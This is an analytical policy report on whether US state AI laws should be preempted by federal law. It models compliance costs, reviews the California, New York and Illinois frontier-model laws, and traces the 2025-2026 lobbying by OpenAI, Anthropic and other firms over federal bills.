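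If one unit in the model is $10,000, Engine's range puts f between 1.5 and a little over 6, which includes the invented value of 3. Start-ups reported these figures to a group campaigning on the issue, so they may be high. But they are similar to the official costs that Rinehart broke down, about $29,000 to $40,000 per firm in the first year, although those are for one state's unusually demanding rules.

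These costs seem to contradict the model, in which the start-up was better off under local rules. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, argues that large companies can manage differing state rules but start-ups face an "insurmountable barrier to entry." The model's start-up, however, works in only five places, like a robot company with a few dozen machines, whereas an online start-up may have customers in every state from its first week.

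Suppose an online start-up makes the same 40 before compliance costs, but from customers in 50 states instead of five. Complying with 50 sets of rules would cost it 150, for a loss of 110, while a single law would leave it with a profit of 20. It would want a single law however slim the chances of getting one, because without it the company would have to turn away customers in most states. Small robot companies and small software companies can therefore have opposite interests in preemption.

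Many privacy laws reduce this problem by exempting small firms. Virginia's law applies to companies that handle the data of more than 100,000 of its consumers, or more than 25,000 if they make most of their money by selling data. An online start-up with 200,000 customers spread across the country would probably have too few in Virginia to be covered. Its compliance costs would rise as it grew and could better afford them.

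A firm can also reuse some of its compliance work when it faces a new law. In the survey that Roland-Holst and colleagues used, 83 percent of companies subject to the EU's privacy law expected to reuse some of that work in California. The first strict law may therefore cost a firm much more than the next, which favors companies that already operate in several countries.

### Whether compliance costs keep out rivals

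The EU law offers some evidence on r, the profit a firm gains when rules hold back its competitors. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. European firms cut the data they stored by 26 percent and their data processing by 15 percent, as if data had become 20 percent more expensive. But data is a small part of most firms' spending, so on average their total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.5 percent.

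Small firms bore more of the GDPR's cost than large ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as the research's most robust finding, more so than the 2.1 percent fall in technology firms' profits that it also cites. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reviews a study by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, which found that websites used fewer outside providers of advertising and tracking tools after the law took effect. The market for these tools became 17 percent more concentrated, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. In Buckley and colleagues' interviews, small businesses called the law "overkill and overwhelming."

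Large firms can evidently gain from a rule that burdens their smaller competitors, but the EU law applies across the whole union, so it is not evidence that they gain more from a patchwork. In the model, only local rules exclude rivals. If a single national law excluded them equally well and also added 4 per place, the large firm would earn 580 from it instead of 380. The chance below which the firm prefers local rules would fall from 0.47 to 0.31. Excluding rivals is a reason to defend local rules only if those rules do it better than a national law would, as the cable operators' city franchises did.

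### Estimates for state AI laws

Business groups published two large estimates of the economic effects of state AI laws in November 2025, while Congress was considering whether to preempt them. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, warned that state rules could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. They took a projection that Colorado's law on AI and discrimination would reduce productivity in the state by 1 percent and applied the same loss to the whole country.

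That calculation measures the cost of strictness rather than of differing rules. It applies Colorado's law everywhere, so d is 1, and a federal copy of that law would cost the same. This supports an argument against Colorado's approach, but not for preemption itself. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) lists Colorado among the states that have since rolled back or narrowed their AI legislation.

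CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, claimed in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $561 billion was extra tax revenue. CCIA took a forecast that AI would raise national output by 1.5 percent by 2035, calculated the tax on the increase, and credited preemption with all of it. For this to be right, state laws would have to wipe out the entire forecast gain from AI. The other $39 billion depends on the assumption that uniform rules would increase the use of AI among federal contractors by 20 percent.

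Neither estimate measures d × f, the cost of following several different AI laws instead of one. According to CCIA, state legislators introduced 1,134 bills to regulate AI in 2025 and enacted 131, in 40 states. But this doesn't mean that any one company must follow 131 different sets of rules, since many of the laws may not apply to it and others may require the same thing.

### How many different sets of rules there are

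State privacy laws have turned out more alike than ITIF assumed in 2022. By January 2026, 20 states had passed general privacy laws, most of them based on Virginia's, though California's and Maryland's are stricter (Crenshaw, 2026). A later ITIF report, *The State of Privacy* (Johnson, 2026), still calls the patchwork unworkable in the long term but finds more agreement than disagreement among the laws. A company that serves all 20 states may therefore be closer to the model's case of three rule sets than to its case of 20. States could reduce the number further without Congress. The Buckeye Institute's *A Federalism Opportunity in A Congressional Failure* (2023) proposes formal compacts among them.

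State laws on the developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI laws, have converged faster. California's and New York's laws at first differed markedly in their definitions, duties and penalties, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, but New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's more closely. Dunne writes that Illinois followed in July with a law that shares their scope, definitions and main duties. The Illinois law also requires annual independent audits of large developers, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). OpenAI has encouraged states to pass matching laws, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism," which would reduce d without an act of Congress.

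A firm can also reduce d on its own by following the strictest rule everywhere, as Dunne expects many AI developers to do. In the model, the large firm earns 100 by following 20 different sets of rules. If it met one strict standard in all 20 places, with a burden of 4 per place instead of 2, it would earn 20 × 6 − 3 = 117. The strict standard would remain the better choice until its burden reached 4.85 per place. Above that, the firm would earn more by following each place's own rules, and a new state law stricter than the others would again add to its costs.

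## What AI companies have asked for, 2025 to 2026

The United States has no general federal law on the safety of AI models, but California, New York and Illinois have state laws. Since early 2025, the companies that build the most capable models have lobbied both Congress and state legislatures. Most say they want a federal standard, but they disagree about how strict it should be and how much power it should leave to the states.

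### Attempts to block state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state and local regulation of AI, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have overridden state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision so that states that regulated AI risked losing federal broadband money. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Later that month the administration's AI Action Plan endorsed a more limited version of preemption, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted.

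Republican leaders tried again that December with the annual defense bill, but gave up after state lawmakers of both parties, parents, faith leaders and unions objected, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the proposal "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in."

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot override state laws by executive order alone, so he told federal agencies to pressure the states. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways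 to preempt state rules under existing statutes.

Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, separately objected to the FCC's efforts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

In March 2026 the White House went back to Congress, asking it to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens." The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports preemption, said lawsuits alone would not be enough because each can challenge only one law at a time and the government has to prove that the law is unconstitutional.

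### What the three state laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers. It does not require outside audits or give officials the power to stop a release.

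The legislature softened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Another amendment barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so the best-known state AI law itself preempts local regulation.

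New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, now closely follows California's law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and a repeated violation can cost up to $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than both by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared bills up to June 2026, found that no state had adopted the strictest proposals and that the bills that became law were more modest and mirrored what companies already did.

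### OpenAI's turn to the states

OpenAI began by asking for federal preemption. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that AI companies cooperate voluntarily with a federal body on testing and security. In return, they would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that China would benefit if American companies had to follow burdensome state laws. Two months later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

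In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom asking the state to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have left OpenAI with few new duties under California's law. OpenAI eventually endorsed the law, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*.

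By May 2026 OpenAI had made state laws part of its plan for a national standard. It wanted enough large states to pass matching laws that together would act as a national rule, which Congress could adopt later. Lehane called the plan "reverse federalism"; normally Congress sets a national rule and the states work within it. The company had already worked on California's and New York's laws, and that month it endorsed an Illinois bill that resembled them but also required audits.

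Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, set out in July what matching laws should contain. A state should require:

- a documented safety framework, with risk assessments that the company publishes along with their results
- reports of serious safety incidents
- independent audits

He said states should not manage major national security risks or conduct highly technical model reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. He also warned of "policy creep," in which each state adds provisions until the laws no longer match, though he accepted that sponsors often have to add them to win votes. He said the mismatch would take money from safety work, especially at small companies. On subjects other than frontier safety, such as protecting children, electricity and AI education, he wanted states to keep experimenting.

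Lehane still considered a federal law essential. He wanted the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. The companies would be subject to audits, incident reporting, security standards and whistleblower protections. He thought the existing state laws would make a federal one easier to pass, because large states had already agreed on much of its content.

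Since March 2025, OpenAI had moved from supporting voluntary cooperation to supporting mandatory duties, and it had come to treat state laws as a step toward a federal standard. It still did not want states to set separate rules on frontier safety. It continued to work at the state level after the federal drafts appeared, endorsing bills in California in September 2026.

### Anthropic's state campaign

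Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has supported state laws for longer and usually wanted them to be stricter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traces this approach to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of large models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He described his part in it in a post on X in December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 published a full translation of the post in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026).

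Amodei concluded in 2024 that SB 1047 would almost certainly be vetoed unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and he did not count Anthropic as large at the time. He wrote several alternative versions, proposed amendments and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but they found even the amended bill too strict. Anthropic sent Newsom a cautiously supportive letter, but Newsom vetoed the bill.

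Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium that the House proposed in 2025. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued that ten years was far too long given how fast the technology was changing, and that the moratorium could leave nobody overseeing AI. He proposed a federal law requiring developers of the most capable models to publish how they test them and address the risks. He wrote that this standard could supersede state laws once it existed. Anthropic was thus open to preemption from the start, provided that a federal rule replaced the state ones.

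In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53. It said that it would prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state rules, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." It also preferred the bill's disclosure requirements to the technical mandates in SB 1047.

Some critics called SB 53 weak. Amodei replied in his December post that Anthropic had earlier drafted a stronger version, which became one of the sources for the bill. He said the bill's author then had to compromise to get at least one other large company to take a neutral position. The Assembly's list of amendments confirms that the bill became weaker, but it doesn't show that a company's objections were the reason.

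The press has described Anthropic's lobbying since then as a "ratchet strategy" of backing successively stricter state laws. Amodei wrote that SB 53's passage allowed the company to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also claimed a key role in Illinois's law, which he considers the strongest in the country.

In Illinois, the strategy brought Anthropic into competition with OpenAI. Gizmodo reported in May that the two companies were backing different bills. Both later praised the law that passed. Illinois legislators may have borrowed from both bills, so OpenAI could reasonably see the law as matching California's, and Anthropic could see it as going further.

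In June 2026, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) why Anthropic now wanted more than disclosure. He wrote that safety advocates had concentrated on transparency laws and similar measures because little else had seemed possible while AI still looked like an ordinary technology. Anthropic published the Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for independent testing of the most powerful models and a way to block dangerous releases. On June 10, as Trump was urging Congress to override state rules, Anthropic asked Congress not to do so without passing a "rigorous" federal law on "catastrophic AI risks," according to The American Bazaar (2026).

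### The Obernolte and Trahan bills

Anthropic made that request six days after Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed federal proposal so far. Their draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, published on June 4, would require large developers to write and carry out plans for dealing with risks before releasing new models, and to report critical safety incidents to CAISI. The 269-page draft would also establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

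In return, the draft would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate many uses of AI, but they could not enforce laws like SB 53 against developers during that time. The time limit was a compromise between permanent preemption and none. When it expired, Congress would have to legislate again or let the states resume regulating.

Safety advocates liked the federal rules more than the preemption. One group complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, first published by Lawfare, called the plan the best federal framework yet proposed on frontier safety, but said its "sweeping" preemption would make it do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

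OpenAI was more favorable. Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward" and thought many of its provisions deserved support, though he did not endorse all of it.

After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's provisions on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it in July. According to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases, the bill's main provisions would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and notify a new Commerce Department official, the under secretary for AI security, of any critical safety incident. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill would cover only companies that invest heavily in AI research and development.

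The sponsors also narrowed the preemption. The FRONTIER Act would still override laws that specifically govern frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but it exempts laws on child safety and some other subjects. This won over some skeptics. Nat Purser, the US policy director of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption and its auditing rules.

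### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

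The draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers and their models periodically. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on about the scale that California's law defines as catastrophic, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

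*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those subjects cover most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require. State laws on child safety and civil rights would remain. States could therefore not set stricter rules on the subjects the draft covered, and it would displace state laws that Anthropic had worked to pass.

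### Objections from safety advocates

The draft angered people who had often been Anthropic's allies. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a license or have to meet any official standard. Charlie Bullock, who had objected to the preemption in the June draft, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

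Hashim also thought the draft would make dangerous models too hard to stop. Courts would decide each case without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The courts would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the text didn't require them to consider the harm the model might cause if released.

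On preemption, Hashim found the draft mostly similar to the FRONTIER Act. The main difference was that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

Several of these critics had been willing to work with the FRONTIER Act, which would displace the same three state laws. They objected less to preemption itself than to how little the federal government would do once the states could no longer act. Anthropic's draft did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules later. Buzbee had identified the same danger in regulatory ceilings nearly twenty years earlier.

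Hashim still thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on companies' security and its treatment of models that escape control or automate AI research. But he thought it was badly timed, because incidents involving AI models that summer had made stronger federal and state laws more likely. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company "found itself on the defensive."

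### Anthropic's reply

A few days after the leak, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, conceded to the critics that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only if it passed "a very strong federal standard." He said any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like." He thought national rules made sense for publishing test results and reporting incidents. States would keep their laws on children, whistleblowers and liability, and courts would resolve ambiguities in the states' favor. The revised version would make clearer that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's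 ability to shut down a model.

He gave a political reason for including preemption. Some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't limit state or federal regulation, so a bill without such limits might never pass. He wanted courts to act quickly on blocking models in an emergency, but also to guard against abuse of that power. He accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government could never block a model, and said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for damage and deaths.

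Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, did not think these changes addressed the main problem. He agreed that officials could abuse a power to block models, but argued that the government should be able to halt a dangerous model first and defend its decision in court afterward. He wrote that a delay that is acceptable in an ordinary workplace safety case could be disastrous if the harm was irreversible. He also denied that the draft was the very strong federal standard Cimino had described.

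At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed a considerably stricter federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would have five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to employees', limits on how fast companies can use AI systems to improve their successors, and rules on how fast companies develop more powerful models.

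A week later, Amodei promised on X that Anthropic would support these measures, responding to an advocate who doubted that the company would support strong laws. He said federal law should serve mainly as a floor, not a ceiling.

Amodei also took responsibility for the leaked draft. He called its preemption too broad and said Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill. He explained that congressional offices had asked what the company's framework would look like as legislation, and that the draft was a quick attempt to show them. He said he had not read it himself, and offered this as evidence that Anthropic was not making a serious push to pass it. That claim is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on the draft's policies.

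He continued to defend the role of the courts. He thought an agency that can block any model at will may become careless about what it approves, while one that has to justify its decisions to a judge is likely to be more rigorous. He was unsure whether Anthropic would write another bill. It might instead publish a looser framework, then support or seek to amend state and federal bills depending on how well they fit it.

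### Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the investors

The other large companies have put more effort into limiting state safety laws than into supporting them. In March 2025, Google asked the White House to support federal legislation that would prevent a patchwork of state laws, especially on frontier model development. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to adopt the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticized the moratorium.

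Meta has concentrated on state elections. In 2025 it set up political committees, including one in California, to support candidates friendly to AI, and said that inconsistent state rules threatened American innovation. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state races that year. Technology companies together spent about $40 million on lobbying in California in 2025, according to a CalMatters estimate cited by Gizmodo.

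Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has preferred to challenge state laws in court. In late 2025 it sued California over a law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. It then sued Colorado over a law on AI and discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case. Colorado's legislature passed a replacement before the courts had decided the case. In 2024, however, Musk said that California should probably pass SB 1047.

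Among investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has been the most active. It argues that Congress should regulate how developers build models, while states should punish harmful uses of AI under laws that apply to everyone. It also says start-ups suffer most from differing state rules because they have few lawyers.

The firm is a main backer of Leading the Future, a political committee that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million and had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also backs it, but OpenAI does not. The committee wants a national framework and opposes candidates who favor strict state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI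 safeguards. Amodei later said the company had funded opposition to Leading the Future as part of its campaign against the worst attempts at preemption.

### Federal legislation in December 2026

While the House considered the FRONTIER Act, Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked on a separate Senate bill. LaCasse reported for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that people familiar with the negotiations said the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was a large part of the motive. Coxon had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction.

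The Senate bill would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could then challenge the decision in federal court. This is close to the sequence Mowshowitz wanted, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court before blocking a model. The bill would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By mid-September the senators had not published a text, and they still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

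Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, offered her own framework that fall. Responding for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it preempted state rules.

The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Main duties for developers | State laws it would override |
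|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | None | Most AI regulation, for ten years |
| Obernolte and Trahan draft, June 2026 | Plan for risks before releasing a model; report critical safety incidents | Laws on the development of AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Publish safety frameworks; undergo independent audits; report critical safety incidents | Laws specifically on frontier AI, but not on child safety and some other subjects |
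| Senate talks, September 2026 | Design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks | State AI laws, to an extent still under negotiation |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Undergo periodic outside evaluations | Laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not on child safety or civil rights |

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's is about to take effect. Amodei expects an intense few months for AI legislation and says he will lobby for strong rules himself, in Washington and in the states.

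## What the explanations predict for AI companies

The four explanations may not carry over to AI companies, because AI models don't have to operate on public streets as delivery robots, ride-hailing cars and scooters do. Each explanation still implies a prediction about how AI companies will behave, and their lobbying since 2024 offers a rough check. The check is rough because it is easier to fit a theory to past events than to predict future ones.

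| Explanation | Prediction for AI companies | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Local control is second best | Support for state laws fades as a federal deal nears | Mostly untested, because no deal has come close |
| Local control is the price of permission | Companies accept state power in return for permission to launch | Wrong |
| Firms use rules against rivals | Companies back duties that they already meet and competitors do not | Half right |
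| Firms lobby where they are strongest | Companies' positions follow who holds power | Mostly right, but hard to prove wrong |

### Whether support for state laws fades

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would prefer a federal standard, and Anthropic's leaked October draft would have overridden state laws the company had helped pass. Both facts fit the view that state laws are second best.

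The timing is less clear. OpenAI endorsed more California bills in September 2026, while senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. But by the end of that month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

The state laws also make it easy for companies to support both state and federal regulation, because a company that backs these laws today gives up little if Congress acts later. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, if the state finds that law's requirements for incident reporting and independent audits at least equivalent to its own. California's SB 53 has a similar clause, but only for incident reports.

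Amodei's promise in December that federal law should serve mainly as a floor is harder to explain, because a company that wanted one rule would ask for a ceiling. But he made the promise after weeks of criticism, and Anthropic has not yet proposed a bill that would fulfill it.

### Permission that nobody needs

Starship needed a statute before its robots could use most sidewalks, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without asking any legislature. The state laws on frontier models add duties without legalizing anything, so a developer gains no new permission by making concessions.

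Illinois comes closest to requiring permission, though its rule is more like registering a business than getting approval to operate robots on sidewalks. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement names the company's offices, major owners and contacts. The act does not let officials reject the statement because they consider a model dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fee.

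The explanation could become relevant if Congress gave officials the power to block unsafe models, as the Senate negotiators proposed. A developer would then need the government to allow a launch and might offer concessions in return.

### Duties that competitors do not meet

AI companies tend to support duties that they already meet. In SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that major developers already published safety frameworks as an industry practice. It added that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient, so those companies presumably had to spend more to comply.

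Competitors who suffer are harder to find. Most start-ups fall below the revenue threshold for the main duties, and OpenAI and Anthropic can't both have expected Illinois's law to hurt the other more. Gizmodo reported competing bills, but Capitol Wolf's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* describes both companies as supporting SB 315, which the House passed 110 to 0, throughout its process. The two companies might have hoped to burden a third, such as Meta or xAI, but there is no direct evidence of that.

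Supporting the laws would also be a poor way to hurt rivals, because the laws barely affect a rival's marginal cost. Writing a safety framework or undergoing an annual audit costs roughly the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a billion. These fixed costs can deter newcomers, but a company with $500 million in revenue can afford an auditor. A rule that delayed each new model by months would harm competitors far more.

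The incentive may grow as the laws reach more companies. Only a handful of models now exceed the laws' computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Developers that have complied for years would then compete with many that have not.

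### Following power

OpenAI's record fits the venue-choice explanation well. It first asked a sympathetic White House for relief from state laws, then turned to the large states after Congress had twice failed to block those laws. Meta has spent money on state elections, and xAI has gone to court.

Anthropic made the same kind of choice between branches of government when its draft bill left the decision to block a model to the courts. Hashim attributes this to the company having been "targeted by a capricious executive branch." He quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. On that reading, the company expected fairer treatment from courts than from the administration.

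But Anthropic has also lobbied where its chances were poor. In June 2026, for example, it asked a Republican Congress for a strict federal law. It may have been preparing for a friendlier Congress, and that possibility makes the explanation hard to disprove.

According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress starting in January, which will allow a better test. If the explanations are right, companies that want strict rules will then put more of their effort into Congress, while companies that want light rules will rely more on the White House, the courts and Republican states.

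### Conviction as an explanation

A company may also support state laws because it believes the risks of its product require them. Leaders of several AI companies have warned publicly that their technology might cause a catastrophe. The older cases provide little evidence about this motive, since Uber, for example, never cited such a risk to ask Texas for stricter rules.

Anthropic provides the best evidence that an AI company can want more than cheap and predictable rules. A company with only that aim could have stopped at supporting disclosure requirements, but Anthropic tried to save SB 1047 when other developers found even the amended bill too strict, and its proposals have become stricter since. The limits on self-improving AI that Amodei proposed in November 2026 go well beyond anything a state has enacted.

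Sceptics answer that Anthropic's draft bill mattered more than its speeches. Hashim thought the bill read as if business interests had won out over safety concerns. He pointed out that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had recently said that AI systems might be fully able to improve themselves as early as 2027. A company that expected the technology to change so fast had little reason to propose rules that only Congress could update.

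This is a serious objection, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is insincere. The company may believe that officials would misuse the power to block models, and a government that punished careful developers for political reasons could make AI less safe. Still, the text it showed to Congress protected developers better than the FRONTIER Act did, just when lawmakers were most willing to act.

Conviction also better explains how strict a rule a company wants than which level of government it wants to make the rule. Lehane, for OpenAI, argued for a single standard on safety grounds. He dismissed a "performative or virtue signaling approach" and warned that chaos among the states would only produce more chaos. Someone who sincerely feared catastrophe could agree with him, or could prefer state laws because Congress has passed nothing.

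If a company backs a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, that suggests it is acting from conviction rather than interest. Suppose a mandatory test delays every new model by four weeks. A developer that releases six models a year bears 24 weeks of delay, compared with eight for a rival that releases two. If the first developer campaigns for the test anyway, interest is a poor explanation. Support for the three state laws doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because their burdens are small and fall on all large developers in much the same way.

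A company's support for limits on the pace of development is ambiguous evidence of its motives, because such limits would restrain the leading company first but could also stop others from catching up. Anthropic's motives would be clearer if it supported letting an agency it distrusts halt a model before defending the decision in court, or if it campaigned for a federal law that left every state free to pass stricter rules.

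### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI developer can sell in every state from the first day, like the online start-up in the worked comparison. It therefore never goes through the stage when a robot company needs favorable rules in only a few cities.

The harm from an AI model doesn't stay in one place either. If a delivery robot hits someone, the accident happens in the city that allowed the robot, so it makes some sense for each city to decide whether to take the risk. But a cyberattack carried out with a model could cause damage in a state that had banned the model.

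Differing state rules, however, cost frontier developers less than they cost robot companies, because one safety framework can work for several states when their laws are as similar as these three. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises developers to check whether their existing frameworks will satisfy New York.

The differences among the three states' laws are mostly easy to manage. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the usual deadline in all three. The main additional cost is Illinois's annual audit, which begins in 2028. So companies that complain about a patchwork of frontier AI laws are mostly worried about laws that states haven't passed yet.

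### How far the state laws reach

Uber could avoid California's permit rule by trucking its test cars to Arizona. Whether an AI developer could avoid a state's law by moving its work elsewhere depends partly on how that law defines its scope.

SB 53 applies to any person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and it contains no specific language about a developer's activity within California (DLA Piper, 2025). New York's RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York" (quoted in MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois uses similar words only in the section on disclosure statements, so the sections that require a safety framework, an audit and incident reports have no such limit.

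These differences hardly matter for a company that sells its models to the public. Crowell & Moring reads the laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which includes practically every major developer in the world. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would keep the same duties unless it also stopped serving customers in those states.

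The clauses could matter for models that a company uses only internally. California and Illinois require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. If a developer trained a model in Texas and used it only there, New York's law would probably not apply. California's and Illinois's laws, as written, seem to apply, but the company could argue that a state has no authority over work done entirely elsewhere.

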